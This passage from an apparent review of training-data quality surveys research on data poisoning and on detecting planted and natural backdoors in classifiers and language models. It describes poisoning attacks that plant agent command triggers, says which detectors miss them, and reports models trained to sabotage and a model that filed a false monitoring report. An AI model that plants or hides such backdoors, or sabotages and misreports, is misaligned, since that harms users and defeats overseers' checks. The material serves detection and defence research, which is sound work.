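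Filters trained to recognize good text did no better. When Zhang and colleagues ran DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier on its own, it accepted 42.6% of the service's text but only 11.2% of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which rates how educational a page is, gave the service's text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb pages. The researchers also filled web pages with nonsense from a program that strings words together. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9% of these pages, but changing only the punctuation cut that to 16.4%.

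Checking the content itself is harder to automate. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human reviewers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each model's agreement with the reviewers was between 0.16 and 0.57. Agreement among the three reviewers was 0.92 on a similar scale. A developer can do better with something reliable to check against, such as the database of medical relationships that Alber and colleagues used or tests that show whether a program works, but most web text has neither.

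A developer who can't find every false document can still estimate how common they are. To measure a share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers need a random sample of at most about

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

documents, however large the corpus is.

A few days spent carefully reading such a sample could show that a corpus contains a lot of ordinary error, but would almost certainly miss an attack of 250 poisoned documents. In the earlier made-up corpora of 100 million documents, 384 random documents would include about 38 unreliable ones if 10 million were unreliable. If 250 were poisoned, the chance of including even one would be about 0.1%. The sample would not locate the other unreliable documents, but it could show which sources deserve a closer look.

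### Measuring slant

Careful reading doesn't reveal slant when every document is accurate. The developer has to count documents across the whole collection.

Take the company that wants balanced articles for its news editor. Suppose it collects 10,000 articles and wants half from each of two parties' supporters. If it chose them fairly at random, one party's share would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of

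√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. A share of 53% would be six standard deviations too high, so the company could be almost certain that something other than chance had tilted the selection.

The company also needs to sort the articles by party. If its software puts 10% of each party's articles on the wrong side, a true share of 53% appears as 52.4%, which is still clearly too high. Software that made more mistakes about one party than the other could hide a real slant or make balanced data look slanted.

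Slant can thus be easy to detect once the developer knows what to count, but the company might balance its articles by party and never notice that almost all of them come from large cities. The difficulty is similar with Tran and colleagues' spectral detector, where a small planted group would stand out if the developer knew which direction to examine.

Counting sources is an easy first step because it needs only web addresses. Gururangan and colleagues counted the sources in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. It contains pages from about 311,000 domains, but 1% of those domains supply 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* contribute 1.5% each, and most of the other leading sources are also British or American news organisations.

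Developers can count languages too. Only 28.1% of Zhang and colleagues' unfiltered sample from Common Crawl was in English. Filters built for English datasets discard nearly all the rest, so a model trained only on the result would miss most of the crawled text. Developers make this choice openly, but it still determines whose accounts of a war or an election the model learns from.

Filters can also add unintended slant. If two groups write equal numbers of pages and a filter keeps 20% of one group's pages and 10% of the other's, the first group's pages make up two thirds of those remaining, even if the filter removed no false statements.

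Gururangan and colleagues found signs of such an effect in the rebuilt GPT-3 filter. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 high school newspapers and matched each school's postal area with census data. Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas tended to get higher scores, although where students live has no obvious connection with whether their articles are true. The schools all used the same website template, so they are not a representative sample, and the study did not measure the effect on a finished model.

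Every such measurement needs a reference, and people can reasonably disagree about which one to use. If 53% of the company's articles support one party, the collection leans towards that party compared with an equal split. But if the party won 58% of the vote, the same collection leans against it compared with the electorate. Neither reference would suit articles about whether a vaccine works, because the evidence may be almost entirely on one side.

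The developer chooses the reference, sometimes by relying on other people's choices. OpenWebText imitates a collection of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, so Reddit's users decided which pages counted as good. According to 2016 figures cited by Gururangan and colleagues, 71% of those users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal, compared with 19% who were conservative. Comparing a new dataset with OpenWebText would show how closely it matched the pages those users liked, so any slant the users shared would count as normal.

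Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because the right selection of text depends on what the model is for. Slant therefore differs from poison and wrong labels in that two competent developers could agree on what a corpus contains and still disagree about whether anything needs fixing.

### When someone puts it there on purpose

These measurements don't show why the data is wrong or one-sided, so evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere. Poison Fountain is an unusually clear case because its makers state their aim. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports a statement on the project's website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The developer also runs a public Reddit forum about the service and announced 11 new versions there between February and June 2026.

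The service's output is poison by intent, but its effect would probably be closer to that of random error, because the defects range from invented sports teams to code that does the opposite of what it should. An attacker who only wants to make models worse can plant mistakes that have no feature in common, although the experiments on scattered error suggest that this would take a lot of them.

Zhang and colleagues found only 14 documents from the developer's own feed in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. Other website owners can pass the same feed to crawlers, so the archives may hold more under other addresses, but the one independent site the researchers checked did not appear there. They did not train a model on the output, and its effect on a finished model remains unknown.

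They identified the 14 documents by web address. The service writes new text for each request, so a developer can't find its output by searching for known passages. If someone copied the code into an ordinary GitHub project, the address would no longer identify it, and the remaining evidence would be much the same as that left by a careless programmer's mistakes.

Nepenthes, another tool that website owners use against AI crawlers, wastes a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of linked pages filled with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from the maze, which the dataset's language filter had rated as English with 98.5% confidence. This case is harder to classify as poison or unreliable data, because the answer depends on whether the operator also hoped to damage a model.

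Jokes raise a similar problem. In June 2026, an AI-generated answer from the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely said that President Trump had died of rabies. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) blames the error partly on the AI's poor handling of its sources and partly on r/poisonai, a Reddit group that aims to get misinformation into AI models. The answer drew on search results, so the episode is not evidence that anyone had changed a model's training data, but crawlers could collect the same Reddit posts for training.

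The group's name and stated purpose suggest an attack, but in AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit spokesperson said the company had taken no action because the group is clearly satire. Both may be right, since someone can write a joke for human readers and hope that a machine will believe it. A fact-checker could reject this claim without deciding whether it was an attack, satire or both.

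Advertising can be harder to judge because every sentence in it may be true. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that poisoning groups do much the same thing as companies that try to influence AI-generated answers, and that whether the activity is poisoning or a brand campaign might depend on your perspective. Under the strict definition, even accurate praise of a product is poison if the company publishes it to change what future models recommend. Evidence of that intent would be in the company's marketing plans and contracts.

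A government could do the same with news. Suppose it pays hundreds of websites to publish accurate but selective reports about a border dispute, and a model later repeats the government's account. The campaign might have worked, or hardly anyone else might have written about the dispute, leaving what researchers call a data void. The government's reports would have filled that void whether or not anyone wrote them for crawlers. A developer could compare the model's answers about the dispute with its answers about subjects that the independent press covers thoroughly. If the model repeated the government's line only where other coverage was scarce, a data void would be the more likely explanation. Even then, the government might have chosen the subject because coverage was scarce, and showing that would take ownership records, payments or internal instructions.

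Platforms and employers often have evidence that a developer can't get from the text. Reddit told AdNews that it uses language models to look for coordinated patterns of fake behaviour. Reddit can see which accounts posted what and when, but a crawler that saves only the words loses much of this information.

The same is true of people who label data for pay. When Chong and colleagues first had workers check film and product reviews, some spent unreasonably little time on each one and often disagreed with both experts and other workers. After they added stricter conditions, agreement among the workers rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 for product reviews, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Film reviews on which the workers reached no majority fell from 552 to 358.

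Chong and colleagues describe this as fraud, but the workers probably wanted to finish quickly, not to change a model. Their labels are therefore unreliable data, even though the carelessness was deliberate. The recorded times revealed their haste, which no single wrong label could have done, because an honest misreading can produce the same label. A worker who wanted to slant the labels could spend a normal amount of time on each review and change only the ambiguous ones, where honest workers also disagree.

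## Planted and accidental backdoors under the same detectors

An odd token planted in training data differs from a mislabelled film review in both the intent behind it and the kind of flaw it produces. Planted and natural backdoors allow a closer comparison because they are the same kind of flaw and differ only in origin, and researchers have run the same detectors on both.

A classifier learns whatever features separate the categories in its training data. Ordinary training doesn't make it use the whole object, so one strong feature can be enough to determine its answer. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested a public ImageNet model that distinguishes hummingbirds from juncos, which are small songbirds. They pasted a 25 by 25 pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak into the corner of hummingbird pictures, and the model classified 78% of them as juncos. Nobody had attacked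 this model. It had learned to rely too heavily on a small part of a junco's appearance.

The same thing happens with text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped its classification of 90% of the test reviews in two collections. They don't explain why this word works, but reviewers often mention the website Rotten Tomatoes, so the model may have learned to connect the word with bad films.

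### Searching for an unknown cue

A developer who suspects a backdoor in a finished classifier doesn't know which trigger to try, but can work backwards from the answer. In trigger inversion, software picks an answer t, makes an arbitrary change to some clean images, and adjusts the change until the model answers t for nearly all of them. In simplified form, the search that Tao and colleagues use minimises

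L(f(g(x)), t) + λ(d/β)^b.

Here g(x) is the altered image, f is the model, L measures how far the model's output is from t, and d is the size of the change. The second term, with b above 1, grows steeply as d approaches and passes the limit β, so the search favours small changes. The constant λ balances the two terms. If a small change makes the model output t for almost every image, the model has a backdoor. The calculation doesn't depend on how the backdoor arose, which fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that triggers are ordinary features.

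Tao and colleagues used 20 published kinds of planted backdoor to guide the design of searches for several families of trigger, including patches, blended images and changes of style. They checked that the searches recovered working triggers from models with planted backdoors, then ran them on 56 clean models from the internet, of which 40 classified images, 14 handled text and two analysed software. The searches found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners designed for planted backdoors found 24, 53 and 65.

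The 315 backdoors are only those that Tao and colleagues' own searches found, and everything the older scanners found was a simple patch, so 65 out of 315 should not be read as a detection rate of 21%. Some of the 315 are also backdoors only in a loose sense. One type covers half of a picture with half of a picture of something else. On the CIFAR-10 models, it changed the answer 99.95% of the time on average, which Tao and colleagues don't find surprising.

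Other cases are more worrying. A natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused one ImageNet model to misclassify 94% of 50,000 test images. Tao and colleagues compared it with a planted patch that covered 4.6%.

The researchers traced natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Triggers they built to work on three CIFAR-10 models usually worked more than 70% of the time on other models with different designs trained on the same images. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. A natural backdoor is therefore often a fault in the data that every developer who uses the dataset inherits.

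Detectors that examine incoming images also performed poorly. STRIP, a standard defence, lays other images over each one. A planted trigger tends to force the same prediction whatever is laid on top, whereas the model's prediction for a clean image keeps changing. Tao and colleagues set STRIP to reject 1% of clean images and tested it on natural patches that worked on images of every category. On 17 of 20 models, it let through at least a fifth of the images with the patch. They think the patches escape detection because they consist of features the model normally uses, which blend in with those of the overlaid images.

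### Planted backdoors with everyday triggers

Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, tested STRIP and three other defences on a case between planted and accidental backdoors. They searched two large image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for everyday objects that often appear beside other things, such as jeans or a chair. They then relabelled the pictures that contained the chosen object, so that a model trained on them would treat the object as a trigger. Despite the paper's title, these backdoors were planted, because the wrong labels were deliberate even though the objects were in the pictures by chance.

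All four defences did badly on models trained on six such datasets.

| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Triggers recovered by inversion | Named the attacker's target in 16% of models |
| Activation clustering | Groups in the model's internal responses | Found 9.7% of poisoned images |
| Spectral signatures | Main direction of variation in those responses | Found 65% of poisoned images |
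| STRIP | Answers when other pictures lie on top | Found 4% of poisoned images |

When Wenger and colleagues deleted the images that the spectral method had flagged and retrained the model, the attack's success fell by only 4% on average, possibly because too much poison remained. A fifth of the training images were poisoned in their main experiments. Assuming the method deleted no clean images, removing the 65% of poisoned images that it caught would still leave poison in about 8% of the data, which is a large share for a backdoor attack.

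STRIP failed on both the backdoors that Wenger and colleagues planted and the accidental ones that Tao and colleagues studied. Both kinds of trigger consisted of features that occur in ordinary pictures. STRIP's success seems to depend more on how unusual the trigger is than on whether anyone planted it.

### Telling the two apart

Liu and colleagues wanted scanners to stop reporting natural backdoors as attacks. Most of their test models came from TrojAI, a US government research programme on planted backdoors. In its second round, the models classified artificial traffic signs, and the planted polygon triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS, a scanner that uses trigger inversion, look for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models. In one clean model, two categories of sign were blue octagons that differed only in a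 small symbol in the middle, and the "trigger" that ABS found looked like that symbol.

EX-RAY, their addition to such scanners, starts from a trigger that the scanner has found. It then compares two sets of internal features.

1. It finds the smallest set of features that separates the two categories. If the software swaps these features between pictures of the two signs, the model swaps its answers.
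2. It finds the smallest set that separates pictures of the first sign with the trigger from the same pictures without it.
3. It measures how much the two sets have in common.

Each set is a list, M₁ or M₂, that gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1. EX-RAY treats the trigger as natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > c · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

where c is a threshold between 0 and 1. A second check, of whether each set can do the other's job, can also mark a trigger as natural. A patch that imitates the symbol on the octagon uses the features that distinguish the two signs, so it counts as natural. A coloured polygon that resembles neither sign uses other features, so it counts as planted.

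The table shows results for models with polygon triggers in three TrojAI rounds.

| Round | Detection rate, ABS alone | False alarm rate, ABS alone | Detection rate with EX-RAY | False alarm rate with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 39% | 72% | 3% |
| 3 | 93% | 41% | 79% | 9% |
| 4 | 96% | 70% | 73% | 11% |

EX-RAY removed most of the false alarms, but it also discarded 15% to 23% of the planted backdoors that ABS had caught. In one miss, the planted trigger was a red polygon and the two signs involved differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural. An attacker who knew the categories could choose a trigger like this on purpose.

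Liu and colleagues also tried to repair five clean and five attacked CIFAR-10 models by retraining them to ignore the triggers a scanner had found. They judged the repair by how large a trigger had to be to work afterwards. The average size needed rose from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural triggers and from 19 to 97 for planted ones. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points in the clean models and by 1 point in the attacked ones. Planted backdoors therefore looked easier to mitigate, but the test covered only ten models. Liu and colleagues also doubt that trigger size is a good measure for more complex triggers.

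### Sealed tests

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of the TrojAI programme. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI to protect organisations that obtain models from outsiders and can't inspect the training data. The programme's test team produced 19,264 models, roughly half of them with planted backdoors. The test rounds began with images and moved on to text, game-like tasks, cybersecurity and finally language models.

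In each round, the research teams received some models, were told which ones had backdoors, and built their detectors. They sent these as self-contained software packages to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. The test machines had no network connection, and nobody could examine a model by hand to help a detector. The institute then posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

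Two strategies emerged in the competition, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the developer can compare them with similar models known to be clean or attacked. Trigger inversion needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

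In some later rounds, the test team added backdoors to existing models instead of training new ones. This changed the parameters only slightly, which in some ways made weight analysis easier. A natural backdoor already in the existing model would presumably be in both the clean and attacked copies, so comparing them would not reveal it.

False alarms were the main problem in the early results, so detecting planted backdoors depended largely on learning to ignore accidental ones. According to Liu and colleagues, most teams in the second round stayed below 0.80 for the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. On that round's hidden models, ABS scored 0.74 alone and 0.89 with EX-RAY. In the fourth round, adding EX-RAY raised ABS's score from 0.55 to 0.90.

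### Clean models that looked attacked

Reese and colleagues searched twelve rounds for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine rounds, and there were only one or two in each of the other three. Across all twelve rounds, they made up 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%.

To find what these models shared, the researchers compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size. In some rounds, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which is odd because Liu and colleagues report that the organisers introduced it to suppress natural triggers. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets used.

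These patterns did not appear in every round, and the detectors judged many models with the same settings correctly. Reese and colleagues caution that they have not established a cause, or even that the misjudged models contain natural backdoors. The grocery reviews might have given the models unusual weaknesses, or might have differed so much from the other datasets that the detectors generalised badly.

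In a second study, Reese and colleagues tested natural weaknesses directly. They searched for patches that would make the eleventh round's traffic-sign models give a wrong answer, and tried them on both clean and attacked models. On attacked models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. After they excluded those cases, clean and attacked models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining patch of the same size and position as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. They conclude that natural weaknesses are a different and milder class of flaw, and that they don't appear to have distorted the programme's scores.

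This is the best evidence in these studies that an attack leaves a stronger trace than an accident, but it may not apply to every clean model. Tao and colleagues' small patch worked 94% of the time on an ordinary model from the internet, while the TrojAI models had received varying amounts of training against altered images. The strength of natural backdoors probably depends on how carefully the model was built.

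### Language models

TrojAI began testing language models late and tested few of them. In an April 2024 round, four teams' detectors perfectly separated attacked from clean models, but the hidden test set had only 12 models. If half of them were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models on average would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the six.

The test team also included planted backdoors in that round only if they worked more than 95% of the time. When Reese and colleagues later tried the same four detectors on a set with weaker backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier round on question answering, the median detector's area under the curve fell by less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker. A strong effect on the model can make a backdoor easier to find, but detectors don't always need a strong effect.

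Trigger inversion is harder with text than with images. Software can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the model's answer moves in the right direction, but it can't adjust a word that gradually. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences, and a trigger could also be a topic or something said earlier in the conversation. Weight analysis is difficult in large, complex models because the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

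Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The programme included models of up to 9 billion parameters, but no larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. Its good scores on small classifiers are therefore weak evidence about the models frontier laboratories now build.

### False alarm or true finding

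The results suggest that a crude planted backdoor, in which a fixed shape forces the same answer almost every time, is easier to find than a weaker accidental cue, as common intuition holds. But the tests made the two easier to tell apart than they would be in practice. The test team tried to keep only accurate clean models, because a badly trained model's mistakes can look like a backdoor, and it generally kept only attacks that worked reliably. This left out many of the cases hardest to judge.

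The competition also directed effort towards planted backdoors. A team's score fell when its detector flagged a clean model, even if that model had an exploitable natural backdoor, so teams had reason to filter out such findings. When Tao and colleagues built searches for natural backdoors, they found almost five times as many as the best older scanner did. Part of the gap in detection between planted and accidental backdoors therefore comes from what researchers were looking for.

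Whether a natural backdoor counts as a false alarm depends on why the developer is looking. In the second TrojAI round, EX-RAY cut the number of flagged clean models from 218 to 19, and precision rose from 54% to 91%. A security team looking for attackers would welcome this, but a team responsible for reliability might have lost up to 199 findings. Tao and colleagues also treat natural backdoors as real findings, arguing that they are as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both.

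However, some false alarms don't reflect a real flaw. The organisers supplied 10 to 20 clean images in earlier rounds but only two to five in the fourth. Liu and colleagues found that, with so few images, scanners could easily produce bogus triggers that fooled the model on all of them. A developer can check a supposed trigger by trying it on new images. If it still works, the model has a weakness worth fixing, whether or not someone planted it.

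The security team could not expect 91% precision outside the competition, because attacked models are much rarer there. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. If one model in a thousand had a planted backdoor, the precision of ABS with EX-RAY would be only about 2%, assuming the same true and false positive rates as in the second round.

Retraining a model can weaken a backdoor even if no one knows where the backdoor came from. Tao and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model against patches found by their search, which cut the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 93% to 91%. But triggers that changed the style of the whole picture still worked up to 73% of the time, and those that pasted in half of another picture still always worked.

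## What shows in the finished language model

Retraining can weaken a backdoor that nobody has located, but it is expensive for a large language model, so a developer first needs a reason to suspect a problem. The simplest test is to ask the model questions and check its answers. This works best for ordinary bad data, because a model that has learned a wrong drug dose or a political slant can reveal it whenever the subject comes up, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

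The difference in testing effort can be enormous. If a fault appears in a share r of answers, the chance of missing it in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5% when rn is 3, so a tester needs about

n = 3/r

questions. A slant that affects one relevant answer in 20 takes about 60 relevant questions to find. Suppose a backdoor fires every time but its trigger occurs in only one ordinary prompt in a million. Finding it takes about 3 million prompts.

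The 60 questions must be about the right subject, however, and someone must recognise a bad answer. Alber and colleagues needed a medical database for this. Anyone who can use the model can find ordinary errors, but developers mostly find the ones they thought to test for.

### A backdoor that benchmarks miss

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model in three further stages on clean data, turning it into an agent that does tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

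The table shows the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the finished agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts. It covers only the more effective of two ways of writing the poison.

| Parameters | Trigger that could occur in normal use | Unusual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts favors the attacker, because a backdoor that fired on only about 8% of individual attempts could produce the 92.7% success rate. But an agent may encounter the same trigger many times, and the attacker might need only one success.

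The usual tests did not reveal the attack. Across five general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After the later training, they also did about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Even a tester who knew the trigger could have missed the backdoor by testing too early. The backdoor was weak straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. The model learned that format during fine-tuning on clean data, and the success rate of the more effective trigger rose to 92.0% and hardly changed in the next two stages.

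Hu and colleagues' attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it used roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500, the unusual trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with model size in their tests, but they tested no model above 4 billion parameters. They planted a fixed command and did not test whether a more flexible behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code, would last equally well.

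### Probes on internal activity

A model may contain internal signs of a backdoor even when its answers look normal. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces activations, which are lists of numbers that later layers use. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input.

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that its researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger was present, for example by writing insecure code. To build one probe, the researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction d. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the probe's score is

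h(x) · d.

A high score means the model is likely to misbehave. The area under the ROC curve was 99.3%, even though this one pair of texts contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and normal prompts must have been very prominent in these models. Anthropic warned that this prominence might be an artefact of how its researchers had inserted the backdoors.

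Later results partly support that warning. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on other kinds of backdoor in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Two versions scored between 0.40 and 0.74. Some of these backdoors made the model misjudge the tone of a review or refuse harmless requests, which a probe for dangerous intentions may not detect. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes probes as valuable for many purposes, but the 99% figure doesn't apply to backdoors in general.

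Mahmoud and colleagues did somewhat better with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts and picked the ten features that changed most. A classifier trained on those features for one backdoor scored between 0.60 and 0.81 on other backdoors. The best single feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to use.

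Suppressing such features during fine-tuning can also help prevent a backdoor. When Mahmoud and colleagues suppressed a shared set of them, the success rate of one attack fell from 95% to 3%, but that of another fell only from 32% to 29%.

When the trigger is already known, the signal inside the model can be very clear. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from controls in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. It also reports that the features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off may not disable the backdoor.

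A probe scores individual prompts, so it could flag the trigger when somebody uses it on a deployed model. It can't show whether a model is poisoned before deployment unless the test prompts happen to include the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trying every possible trigger phrase is infeasible, as the TrojAI teams found. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrowed the search in *The Trigger in the Haystack* by using a side effect of fine-tuning, which is that models tend to memorise poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner works in four steps.

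1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Some of these repeat training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures the effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

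The third step looks for three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the fragment when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes less likely. In simplified form, the score of a fragment x is

S(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζB(x),

where A is the attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment, H is the unpredictability of the output and B is the log-probability of the usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

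The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to rule out a fairly high false alarm rate.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments and near-matches often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time. An attacker could train a model to ignore near-matches, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this.

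They describe the method as needing no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the search, but the last step uses separate tests for fixed outputs and insecure code, and other kinds of behaviour would need their own tests. They also assume that fine-tuning installed the backdoor, and they concentrate on fixed triggers. Triggers defined by meaning, such as a subject or a situation, are harder to find. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports reconstructing some of these in toy models but failing in more realistic ones.

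The scanner's search does not depend on motive. If a careless developer fine-tuned a model on examples in which a stray phrase always came before the same useless answer, the scanner could find that phrase in the same way. The scanner would be much less useful for detecting a false claim about a drug, because any prompt about the drug can produce the wrong answer and there is no separate phrase to recover.

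### Comparing a model with its relatives

A developer who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and looked at the first five tokens of each. For position j, they calculated the average difference

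δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before).

This difference, δⱼ, contained information about the fine-tuning data even though the web text was unrelated to that data. Translating δⱼ into words produced terms from the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding δⱼ to the model's activations made the model write text similar to the fine-tuning examples.

To test how much this revealed, they gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and let it put five prompts to the models. Fine-tuning had taught the 33 models false facts, bad advice, a hidden preference or a guessing game. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them, while an agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent given the results got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

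These models had all been trained on narrow datasets whose examples shared a subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed one part ordinary text with ten parts false facts, the trace weakened considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably name even the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. The method is therefore well suited to a small, narrow fine-tuning dataset, whoever supplied it, but it would probably miss a few bad examples scattered through a varied one.

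Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, compare a suspect with models that the tester has trained. They study image classifiers with semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a kind of natural picture unrelated to the classifier's task. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a training company, specifying the data and the training method. It then trains fewer than 30 reference models of its own, some clean and some poisoned, and gives the company's model θ the score

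s(θ) = median distance from θ to the clean reference models.

The authority sets its threshold to maximize the detection rate minus the false alarm rate on the reference models. The method worked best when the authority asked for adversarial training and measured distances on artificial inputs designed to bring out a backdoor. It often separated clean and poisoned models completely.

Natural pictures can accidentally trigger the same kind of response, in what Berta and colleagues call unintended semantic backdoors. Their method could be less sensitive to these backdoors, because the clean reference models come from the same data and may share the fault. The method also seems impractical for a frontier language model, since the tester would have to train several more of them.

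### Audits by other models

Laboratories also use language models to test new models in long, varied conversations. To check how well this works, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work. They ran the automated auditor Petri on these and on two versions without such training, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

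The researcher got all five right and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur. The automated auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three. The auditor had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts of the other two, but averaging the scores obscured this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

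The sabotage didn't stand out in the averages, partly because the two benign models also misbehaved. One gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. Both behaved worse than the version of Claude then in public use. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated scores would have exposed every saboteur if the benign models had behaved as well as that version. Ordinary misconduct can therefore make planted misconduct harder to spot.

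The test may also have been easier than detecting a real attack. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and the auditors already knew that Anthropic's internal work was a sensible place to look. Draganov and colleagues' questioning raised suspicion about every model with a constant planted preference but did much worse on most backdoored ones, which suggests that an unknown trigger would make detection much harder.

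### Bad advice that spreads

Flawed data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Draganov and colleagues cite a case where the examples were insecure code, and the earlier experiments on GPT-4o produced a similar effect with incorrect advice.

This makes some bad data easier to notice. A tester doesn't have to ask about the drug or investment described incorrectly in the training data, because the model may also give alarming answers about something else. But those answers are a poor guide to which data caused them. A tester who saw reckless advice about a hobby would not immediately suspect a set of documents about shares.

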